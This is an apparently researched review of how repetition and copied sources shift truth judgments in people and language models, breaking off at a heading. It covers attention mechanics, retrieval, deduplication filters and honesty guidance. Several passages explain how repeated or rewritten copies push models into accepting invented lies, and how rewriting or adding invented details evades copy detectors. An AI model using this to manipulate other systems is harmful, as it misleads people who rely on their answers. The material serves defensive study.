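The usual explanation is that people take fluency, the ease of reading a repeated sentence, as a sign that the sentence is true. If so, other things that make a sentence easier to process should also make it seem truer. Some experiments with clear fonts and easily understood speakers have found this, but Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, describe the results for visual contrast as mixed. Another explanation, the referential theory, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a sentence mentions, such as lithium and lightness. Both explanations could be right, since stronger links would also make the sentence easier to process.

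*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition raised people's truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what they knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal.

They compared two accounts of how people reach such a judgment. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that the person relies on fluency and answers "true", and G the chance of guessing "true" when neither happens. If people consult their knowledge first, the chance that they accept a false statement is

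(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If they consult fluency first, it is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

If K = 0.6, G = 0.5, and new statements have no fluency (F = 0), both formulas give a 20% acceptance rate for false statements. If repetition then raises F to 0.2, that rate rises to 24% for people who consult knowledge first and 36% for people who consult fluency first. Acceptance of true statements rises from 80% to 84% under both accounts. So repetition makes people worse at telling true from false if fluency comes first, but only makes them readier to answer "true" if knowledge comes first.

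The fluency-first account fitted the data from Fazio and her colleagues better. Schmidt and Heck then tested both accounts in three experiments that varied the share of true statements. Their results also suggested a loss of discrimination, but could not rule out the other account if people know different amounts about true and false statements. It is therefore fairly clear that the effect occurs even when people have the relevant knowledge, but the reason is less certain.

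Most of these studies repeated a statement no more than three times. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) repeated statements up to 27 times. Participants read trivia such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days" and rated how interesting it was. A week later they saw the same statements mixed with new ones and rated the truth of each from 1 to 6. The table gives the average ratings for the 51 people in the first experiment and the 57 in the second.

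| Earlier exposures | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, one earlier exposure raised the average rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 exposures together added 0.61. A logarithmic curve, which rises more and more slowly, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Beyond nine exposures, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

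In people, the effect is robust but modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, Ye and colleagues found that repeated statements were rated truer than new ones by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. The difference depended partly on what people did when they first encountered a statement, and they suggest that judging its accuracy then may weaken the effect. In an earlier study that they cite, labelling headlines "false" removed the illusion, but labelling them "disputed" had little effect.

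### The same test on language models

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. Each simulated participant was a separate run of text-davinci-003, a now-retired version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers wrote 100 new statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". Each participant rated 32 of them for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first. The model had no memory between the two rounds, so the researchers pasted its earlier ratings into the second prompt.

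They fitted a line to the results:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when it is new, r′ is its average rating when it is repeated, and 3.5 is the middle of the six-point scale, so the offset is the gain from repetition for a statement in the middle of the scale. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in the model. Neither people nor the model showed a reliable gain in ratings of interest, sentiment or importance. They also showed no gain in truth ratings when they had also rated truth the first time, which fits the idea that judging accuracy early protects people from the effect of repetition.

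The model resembled people more in how its ratings shifted than in the ratings themselves. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the highest possible, while people gave it 2.0. A prompt that tells the model "earlier you rated the interest of" a statement is also a more explicit reminder than people usually get.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) used the same 100 statements in a more lifelike setting and on newer models. Each model played a social media user scrolling through a news feed. It received five feeds in turn, each with four posts, and could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it. One post appeared in all five feeds, and 15 others appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated post and three claims that had not appeared before, each from 1 to 7.

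The researchers ran this for every statement with ten sets of filler posts, three times per set. They tested four models, three of them at both a low and a high temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The seven combinations of model and temperature produced 336,000 ratings in total.

A quarter of the ratings concerned truth. The rest concerned importance, sentiment or interest, and served as a control for mere exposure, the tendency to rate familiar things more highly. If repetition raises every kind of rating, the model may be responding to familiarity, and repetition may have no special effect on truth ratings. The table shows the difference between each model's average ratings of repeated and unseen posts.

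| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

GPT-5-nano rated repeated posts as less interesting, but its differences in truth and importance were within chance. Llama's truth ratings rose by a tenth of a point while its other ratings fell. Gemma's truth ratings rose by almost a full point, more than any of its other ratings, and Bouleimen and colleagues count this as a genuine illusory truth effect. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more, so they attribute its shift to mere exposure.

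Gemma and Qwen differ less sharply than these labels suggest. Gemma also gained 0.70 points on sentiment, so much of its response was not specific to truth. Qwen's gain on truth was more than twice its gain on sentiment. A higher rating for importance may be reasonable, since a post that appears in every feed has evidently attracted attention.

Repetition raised ratings most for claims that the models otherwise rated low. For Gemma at the higher temperature, the fitted line gives a gain of 0.868 points after five appearances for a claim rated 4, the scale's midpoint, when unseen. The gain shrinks by 0.365 points for each additional point in the unseen rating. By this line, a claim rated 2 when unseen gains 1.6 points, while a claim rated 6 gains 0.1.

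Temperature made no difference, and repeated runs of the same set-up gave almost identical ratings, so the three runs provide little more evidence than one. Repetition, the kind of rating and the choice of model together explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between statements explained 24% and differences between the surrounding feeds of filler posts explained 25%.

The experiment compares five appearances of a claim with none, so it can't show whether the first appearance caused most of the rise, as it does in people. The models were also role-playing, and some of the rise may reflect how training text portrays social media users. All four models are small. Three have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano is the smallest in OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

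Size alone does not explain which models resist repetition, since one of these small models did. Bouleimen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Fastowski and Kasneci, who repeatedly gave models false information. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stayed largely accurate, while Llama-2-13B quickly lost accuracy.

### How attention treats repeated text

These models are all transformers, the design behind nearly every current language model. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each earlier token t a score sₜ and takes a weighted average of the vectors vₜ that those tokens supply:

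output = Σ e^(sₜ) vₜ / Σ e^(sₜ)

The sums run over all the tokens the head can draw on. A higher score means a larger weight, but dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 100%, so one piece of text can gain share only if the rest loses it.

Some attention heads, called induction heads, learn to copy earlier text. If a conversation contains "the bridge opened in 1931" and later repeats "the bridge opened in", an induction head finds the earlier phrase and raises the probability of the token that followed it, "1931". This makes repeated text more predictable, which is the model's counterpart of fluency.

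If the repeated text contains a wrong answer in the form the question asks for, a model can get the question wrong just by copying. But copying "1931" from the sentence about the bridge doesn't answer a question about how true that sentence is on a scale from 1 to 7. To rate the sentence higher because it was repeated, the model needs a further step that turns familiarity into a higher rating, which training may or may not have taught it. That could be why GPT-5-nano and Gemma behave so differently, although both presumably have copying heads.

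As a toy example of averaging, suppose an attention head gives a question a total weight of 6 and a false claim a weight of 1 each time it appears. After n repetitions, the claim's share of the total weight is n / (n + 6).

The head's output can be measured as support for the right answer over the wrong one, in natural log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). In this example, the question contributes +4. The claim might contribute −1, which favours the wrong answer. Or it might contribute +1, even though it asserts the wrong answer, because its vectors carry more than the assertion. For example, if a model has learned that it is a myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the vectors for that claim may also carry the correction.

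| Repetitions | Claim's share | Output if the claim contributes −1 | Output if the claim contributes +1 | Log-odds after as many independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 14% | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 33% | 2.3 | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.9 | 2.1 | −9.9 |
| 100 | 94% | −0.7 | 1.2 | −134.6 |
| Ever more | towards 100% | towards −1 | towards +1 | no limit |

If the claim contributes −1, the preferred answer flips at the 25th repetition, but the output never falls below −1. If the claim contributes +1, no number of repetitions flips the answer, even though the claim eventually receives nearly all of the head's attention. Early repetitions change the output most, just as they changed participants' ratings most in Hassan and Barber's study, but the two effects may have different causes.

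The last column shows the effect of evidence, in the form of independent reports that are each four times as likely if the wrong answer is in fact correct, the same strength as in the earlier calculation with odds. Each report subtracts the logarithm of 4, about 1.39, however many came before it, because the log-odds of independent reports add up, whereas weights in an average have to share a fixed total.

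### A limit to what repetition can do

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a whole model has a limit too. The limit for one head does not establish this, because a real model has many heads in many layers, with other computations between them. In the proof, the prompt contains a question, then a block of text repeated N times word for word, then a short ending such as a cue to answer. As N grows, the vector at the end of the prompt approaches a fixed value in every layer, so the probabilities for the next token also approach fixed values.

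The theorem assumes that each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, and that all the vectors stay within fixed bounds. It also assumes rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding word order in which an attention score depends on the distance between two tokens, and an unlimited context. Real contexts are finite, so the theorem describes a limit that actual prompts may never reach.

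The proof uses the fact that, with rotary embedding, the attention score between two given tokens is a sum of a few sine and cosine waves in the distance between them. These waves have steady long-run averages, so as more copies of the block are added at greater distances, the numerator and denominator of the attention formula, each divided by the number of tokens, converge, as does their ratio.

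That covers the first layer, where the copies enter with identical vectors. After that layer their vectors differ, but copies far into the run still have almost identical ones, so the argument also applies to the second layer and to each layer after it.

In the idealised proof, everything outside the repeated block loses its share of attention, as the question does in the toy case. The limit therefore seems to depend on the repeated text and the ending, and on the question only as far as they reflect it, although Hu and colleagues describe the limit as depending on the question. At any finite length, the question keeps some weight of its own.

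The theory was tested on six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using up to 1,000 repetitions. Some answers flipped almost at once and some only after many repetitions. Others shifted slightly and then stopped changing, or never changed.

The main tests used 2,330 question-answer pairs from three benchmarks. At 1,000 repetitions, 87% to 100% of the layers had settled by a loose criterion, depending on the model and the benchmark. By the strictest criterion, 34% to 95% had settled, which means many layers were still changing slightly.

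The researchers also used the theory to estimate which answer a model would prefer in the long run. In cases where repetition could turn a correct answer into a wrong one, the estimate matched the model's actual preference at 1,000 repetitions 80% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 71% to 86%. The estimate relies on internal numbers from a run that already includes the repetitions, so it can be used to check the theory but can't be used to identify beforehand which questions are safe.

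Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions do not act as accumulating evidence. That is right about the long run, when the effect of repetition levels off, but a model can level off without handling copies correctly. A listener who knows that the later reports are copies should ignore them, whereas a model may keep shifting its answer for hundreds of repetitions and settle on the wrong one. The theorem also covers only identical text, so it does not show how a model would weigh a hundred independent witnesses, who would hardly all use the same words.

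### Argument in long conversations

Long conversations usually contain more than one repeated sentence. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of accumulated arguments and reading material, using much larger models than the repetition experiments. They asked a model to choose between two opposing statements, gave it something to do, and then asked again in the same context. They also tested its behavior with tasks in which its choice of tool implied a position.

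In one set of tests, two models discussed moral dilemmas and possibly unsafe requests. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade them with relevant facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 27.2%. Most of the change in their stated positions came in the early rounds, while their choice of tools kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

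In the other tests, the models read political works of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions. xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The changes were smaller when the models did their own web research, at 10.8% for Grok 4 and 1.7% for GPT-5. The research software tended to keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts.

Bouleimen and colleagues note the mismatch between GPT-5's figures and GPT-5-nano's lack of response to a repeated post, but the two experiments measure different things. Showing a post for the fifth time gives a model no new reason to believe it, whereas each round of a debate supplies new reasons and restates some old ones. A model that changes its position on a moral dilemma after a good argument is not necessarily making an error.

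Some of the shifts may also have been towards caution. Geng and colleagues observe that Claude often refused the unsafe requests, which made it more likely to persuade the other model that a request was harmful. Their results show that long contexts can change what large models state and do, but not how much of the change would remain if the other side had only repeated its conclusion.

One test by Geng and colleagues comes closer to separating a text's arguments from its overall framing. They blanked out up to 200 sentences in each work, choosing those closest in meaning to a survey topic. With three conservative works, Grok 4's shift was 90% on the original text and between 83% and 90% after the cuts. They infer that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific statements on a topic.

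The reverse test complicates that reading. When Grok 4 received only the most relevant sentences from the same works, its shift was still between 77% and 90%. Either part of the text was nearly enough on its own, as one would expect if a book's outlook is plain on almost every page. The shifts for DeepSeek-V3.1, the other model in this test, were much smaller and followed no clear pattern.

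## Do models count copies of one report as separate sources?

Assistants that answer from documents usually use a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search system scores each document for relevance to the user's question and places the best few in the model's context. The model then answers the question or judges whether a claim is true. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) note in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* that the search system typically scores each document on its own. The scores therefore don't account for whether one document repeats another. If a news agency's story is the best match for a question, newspaper reprints of it will match nearly as well, and every document the model receives can be a copy of the same story.

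### How much news is copied

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how common such reprints are. They took a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles published between 2017 and 2019 and looked for near-copies at different outlets.

Their detector breaks the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping sequences of five words. "The council will close the old bridge" has three of them, starting at "the", "council" and "will". If A and B are the sets of sequences in two articles, their similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either:

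J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair of articles would take about 20 billion comparisons, so the detector uses hashing. A hash function turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. The detector keeps only the smallest number from each article, and two articles match if those numbers are the same. This happens when the sequence with the smallest number across both articles appears in both. Every sequence is equally likely to be that one, so the chance of a match is J. The detector repeats this with 64 hash functions and uses the share of matches to estimate J. It links two articles as copies if the estimate is about 0.6 or higher.

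It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and many articles' near-copies were missing from it. Metales and colleagues call each group of linked articles a chain. Most of the 12,243 chains involved two outlets, but 165 involved 11 to 50.

The researchers also classified 150 linked pairs, using labels that an AI assistant had drafted. In 52 pairs, both outlets carried the same agency story, and in 40 they had the same owner. Another 31 came from syndication, press releases or an aggregator. The remaining 27 were errors, caused by shared text such as login pages. Removing that text eliminated nearly all the errors in the labelled pairs and left the overall figure at 18.9%.

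### Three copies of an unfamiliar claim

To test how copies of a report affect a model's judgment, Metales and colleagues invented people, facts about them and lies that contradicted those facts. They asked four models to act as fact-checkers. Each prompt listed one or more short reports, such as a sentence from the "Metro Tribune" giving someone's place of birth, and asked whether the claim was true. The models were Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Microsoft's phi4 (14 billion), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. The table shows the percentage of 80 lies that each model accepted.

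| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies and a note that they share one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

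Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the lies. Three copies had a large effect on the two small models. Llama 3.2 changed its answer to "True" on 52 of the 80 claims and never changed it the other way. Gemini Pro's rise could have been due to chance, and Gemini Flash had little room to rise because it already accepted nearly every claim after one report.

The models accepted true claims about the invented people at almost the same rates as lies, since nothing in the prompt could tell them apart. Accepting a lie here is therefore no sign of poor fact-checking. The relevant measure is how much the second and third copies changed the answer, because copies add no evidence to the report they repeat. However, the models could not be sure that these were copies, since each report was one plain sentence and three reporters who had each checked a birth certificate might well write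 the same one. Without the note, the experiment shows how models treat matching reports of unknown origin.

The effect remained when the models could answer "Unsure" instead of having to choose between "True" and "False". The model phi4 answered "True" to 33% of the lies after one report and 96% after three copies. Gemini Pro's rate rose from 11% to 59%, and to 100% when the three reports had different wordings.

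The small models accepted fewer lies after ten copies than after three. The longer prompt may explain the drop for Llama 3.2, whose acceptance also fell, to 40%, when the researchers hid three copies among seven unrelated reports. Phi4 accepted 93% in that test, so prompt length doesn't explain its drop. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but leaving those out only raises its acceptance from 50% to 61%, and the rest of the drop is still unexplained.

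The number of outlets affected how often both small models accepted a claim. Llama 3.2 accepted no claims when three copies came from one outlet, while phi4 still accepted them well above its rate for a single report. phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55% when the three identical reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, perhaps because identical sentences from rival organisations look odd.

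Gemini Pro accepted differently worded reports more often than identical ones. This is a sensible rule of thumb if independent sources tend to use different words, but anyone can create the same variety by rewriting one story.

Prior knowledge partly protected the models. When a lie contradicted facts they had learned in training, three copies raised acceptance from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini Pro.

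### Repeated text and repeated sources

Models may also have to choose between documents that disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or product that differed in one detail, such as the person's nationality. They first measured how probable each answer was when the tables had no named sources, then named a source for each table and measured the change:

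preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Subtracting the second term removes any leaning the model already had towards one answer. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media accounts.

The researchers then had social media accounts outnumber a government agency in three ways, and measured how far each shifted the models' preference.

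| Support for the social media answer | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, even if both copies came from the same account. When it appeared once under two names, they still gave the government's answer. This is stronger evidence about how models treat the independence of sources than the three matching news reports, because the prompt attributed both copies to one account. The models' answers depended mainly on how often the text appeared and very little on how many sources it had.

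Both studies tested Llama 3.2, with different results. It accepted none of the lies in three copies from one outlet, but a table repeated by a single account influenced its answers. The tasks may explain the difference. Metales and colleagues let the model reject a claim outright, whereas Schuster and colleagues made it choose between two equally plausible answers, where a slight preference can determine the choice. Schuster and colleagues also read the answer from the model's next-token probabilities, which left no room for step-by-step reasoning.

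How a system divides its documents can have a similar effect. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented 160 words of evidence for one side of a question as either one record or four, without changing the words or their order. In four small open models, splitting text from one document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Many search systems cut long documents into passages before ranking them, so a long article may gain influence just because the software cut it into more pieces.

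### Copies compared with different documents

Copies of a document do not always change a model's answer. Ross and colleagues asked four models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, 1,900 questions about fictional events, almost none of which the models could answer without documents. The researchers supplied up to five documents, each containing enough to answer the question. These were exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents of different kinds, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopaedia entry.

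The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 72.6% of questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five different kinds of document, it reached 87.8%. Across the four models, the different documents raised accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points, while exact copies changed it by at most 4.

None of these documents contradicted each other, so the experiment measured whether a model could find an answer, not which sources it favoured. A second copy of a document can't help much if the model missed the answer in the first. The different documents all described the same made-up events, so they weren't independent sources. They may have helped because some kinds of document are easier to use. Given a single document, the models answered 80% of questions correctly from an encyclopaedia entry but only 53% from a social media post.

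In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether documents change a model's answers, using real web pages about contested questions such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each of four models first answered without documents, then received up to ten that opposed its answer. Separate web pages reversed 63% to 68% of the answers, depending on the model, and paraphrases of a single page reversed 70% to 77%.

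However, when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 changed its answer, it needed fewer separate pages (1.3 on average) than paraphrases (1.7). The advantage of paraphrases also shrank when the context already contained a page from each side, and for this model separate pages then had more effect. The pages had no source names or dates, so the models could judge them only by their content. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the argument clearer than it was on the original page.

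The order of documents also matters. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence. Copies of the most relevant story could therefore benefit from their position as well as their number, because their similar relevance scores would put them together near the top.

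Kawada and Kellis (2026) provide the clearest evidence that models don't simply count each copy as a separate source. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, they fitted a rule to how models respond to single messages and found that most models discounted exact repetitions much more than the rule predicted. This suggests that these models are somewhat sensitive to shared origins, at least when the wording is identical. But a message's claimed source also affected how much weight models gave it, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed that source.

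### Telling the model that the reports share a source

In the experiment with invented people, the note under the reports described them as "reprints of one and the same wire story". A model that used this information correctly should have treated the three copies as one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 showed no significant change. Gemini Pro accepted none of the lies. It had accepted 64% after a single report without a note, so it did more than count the three copies as one. It also rejected every true claim about the invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning.

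Part of this difference comes from the forced choice. When Gemini Pro could answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims after one ordinary report, so the two cases look much more alike.

For some models, a table listing the same wire-story number beside each report lowered acceptance more than the note did. Acceptance fell to 42% for Llama 3.2 and 49% for Gemini Flash, but stayed at 88% for phi4. A false note that the reports were independent did not significantly change acceptance for any model.

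Instructions also had limited success with the conflicting tables. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of repetition but usually did not restore the original preference for the government agency.

Further training worked better. Researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when the table appeared once. With an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79% when an unattributed table opposed a government one, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. It is unclear whether this would carry over from duplicated tables to ordinary documents.

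Much stronger models can do the arithmetic when given the numbers. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports on a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how correlated their errors were, from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical reports). The table shows how many independent reports a source is worth when its three reports agree, and the weight that Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smaller model, gave it.

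| Correlation | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

In the last row, the three reports provide only as much evidence as one, so they should raise an even chance to 65%. The weight Haiku gave them would raise it to about 86%. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, also gave copied reports too much weight, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed close to the starting probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in nearly all of the 2,976 cases. Opus and Sol ran with a reasoning mode on, while Haiku and Luna ran without one, which may account for some of the gap.

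The middle rows show why "count each source once" is too crude. Two reporters on the same newspaper may still have interviewed different witnesses. When the correlation is 0, the reports are conditionally independent even though they have the same source label. In that case, telling Opus and Sol to use only the first report from each source made them less accurate, adding about a third to the squared error that even a perfect reasoner would have. The same instruction made Haiku less accurate at a correlation of 0 but more accurate at 1.

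Real search results do not state how correlated their sources are. The experiment shows that the best models can allow for shared sources once someone has identified them, but it does not test whether the models would notice the sharing themselves.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

Since the small models ignored the note, Metales and colleagues tried removing the copies instead. They simulated a stream of news in which one model judged each claim and a smaller model trained on whatever the judge accepted. Each lie appeared in one original report and ten copies. Showing the judge only the earliest report from each detected chain reduced phi4's acceptance of these lies from 57% to 33%. Across the four judges, acceptance of lies fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, and acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points. Gemini Flash improved least because it usually accepted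 a lie after a single report.

Many lies still got through because one missed copy looks like a second source. The detector recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten was

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%

With twenty copies, the chance would be 81%, so someone spreading a lie can gain by sending more of them.

When phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash each rewrote 200 articles, this detector linked none of the rewrites to the originals. Changing one word can break five of the word sequences it matches, so changing every fifth word leaves none intact.

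Names and figures tend to survive rewriting, so the researchers added a test that compares them. Let E be the set of names, dates, numbers and quotations in an article. The novelty of a later report is the share of these that the earlier one lacks:

novelty = |E(later) \ E(earlier)| / |E(later)|

The test counts the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. It detected 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when phi4 was told to add invented details. It wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it detected only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source without copying each other closely. Reporters who rewrite a press release often add names and figures, which the test treats as evidence of separate reporting.

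Metales and colleagues then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both detectors on them. The table shows the percentage of lies that the two small models accepted, first with every report and then with one per chain.

| How the lie spread | phi4, all | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or lightly edited copies | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
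| Rewrites | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| Two sources that agreed on the lie | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |

The figures for plain copies overstate the detector's performance because the researchers had used the same detector to find those groups of articles, so the rewrites are a fairer test. The models also read only the inserted claim and the outlet's name, so the experiment does not show how they would judge a full article.

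Filtering lowered acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well. Replacing the judge with a rule that accepted any claim with three reports was worse. In the simulated stream, the rule accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims.

Filtering did not help when two sources had agreed on a lie but written separate articles, because such articles can differ as much as two honest reports. Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text at agency credits, outlet ownership and publication times.

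## When a model states a claim, is it endorsing it?

People often read a model's answer instead of the documents behind it, so they need to know whether a sentence in the answer endorses a claim or only reports that a source makes it. The wording alone may not show which. For example, a model can produce the disputed claim "caffeine improves long-term memory" in at least five situations.

| What the user asks for | What the model writes | What marks the act |
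|---|---|---|
| An article's headline | The headline is "Caffeine improves long-term memory". | Quotation marks |
| A summary of the article | According to the article, caffeine improves long-term memory. | "According to the article" |
| The case in favour | Caffeine improves long-term memory, so students should drink coffee. | Only the request |
| A scene in a novel | "Caffeine improves long-term memory," said the professor, pouring a third cup. | The story and its speaker |
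| An answer to the question | Caffeine improves long-term memory. | Nothing, so it is an endorsement |

When someone copies text from a model's reply, any quotation marks stay with it, but the request that prompted the reply doesn't. If a student asks a model for the case in favour of something and pastes the reply into a handout, classmates see a plain assertion. Software that saves notes between sessions can also lose this context, for instance by storing a model's proposal as though the user had agreed to it.

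Making a summary more readable can remove the words that show who made a claim, on what evidence, and how confidently. Suppose an article describes a trial in which 40 students took caffeine or a dummy pill after studying some pictures. The caffeine group remembered slightly more the next day, and the psychologist in charge thinks caffeine may help memories last. "Caffeine helps memories last" reads well but leaves out the trial, its size, the psychologist and the hedge. The choice of verb also matters, because "found" suggests that the result is right, "claimed" suggests doubt, and "reported" leaves the question open.

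A faithful summary includes the article's claim whether or not the claim is true, so it adds no more evidence than any other copy. In the earlier example with odds, a reader who mistook the summary for the model's independent judgment would raise their confidence in the claim from 31% to 64% for no good reason.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and groups its guidance under five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

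In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Model Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. An earlier version, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), gives worked examples of what honesty and transparency involve. Under that version, a model by default must not make intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withhold facts that would change a user's understanding. On contested topics, it should give a fair account of the significant views, with citations where appropriate.

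In one of its examples about uncertainty, a user reports getting dizzy when standing up. A good answer gives the typical cause, a drop in blood pressure, and mentions that there are others, while a bad answer presents that cause as the diagnosis.

The same text asks models to argue a side on request, such as the case for limiting city buildings to three storeys. It also lets them invent government statistics for a satirical article, because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". This makes honesty depend on what the user expects, which seems right within the conversation. But someone who later sees an invented unemployment rate on social media may well expect it to be true.

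Sometimes a model's answer looks like an endorsement because the user can't see the instruction behind it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the model answers "No" and gives reasons. OpenAI accepts this answer, while acknowledging that the user may not know about the developer's instruction.

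*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, is a long description of the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Mowshowitz explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for statements made while playing devil's advocate or a character. The opposite is a sincere assertion, which amounts to an endorsement. In the caffeine table, only the last row is a sincere assertion of the claim. The summary instead sincerely asserts that the article contains the claim.

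### Robin reads from a worksheet

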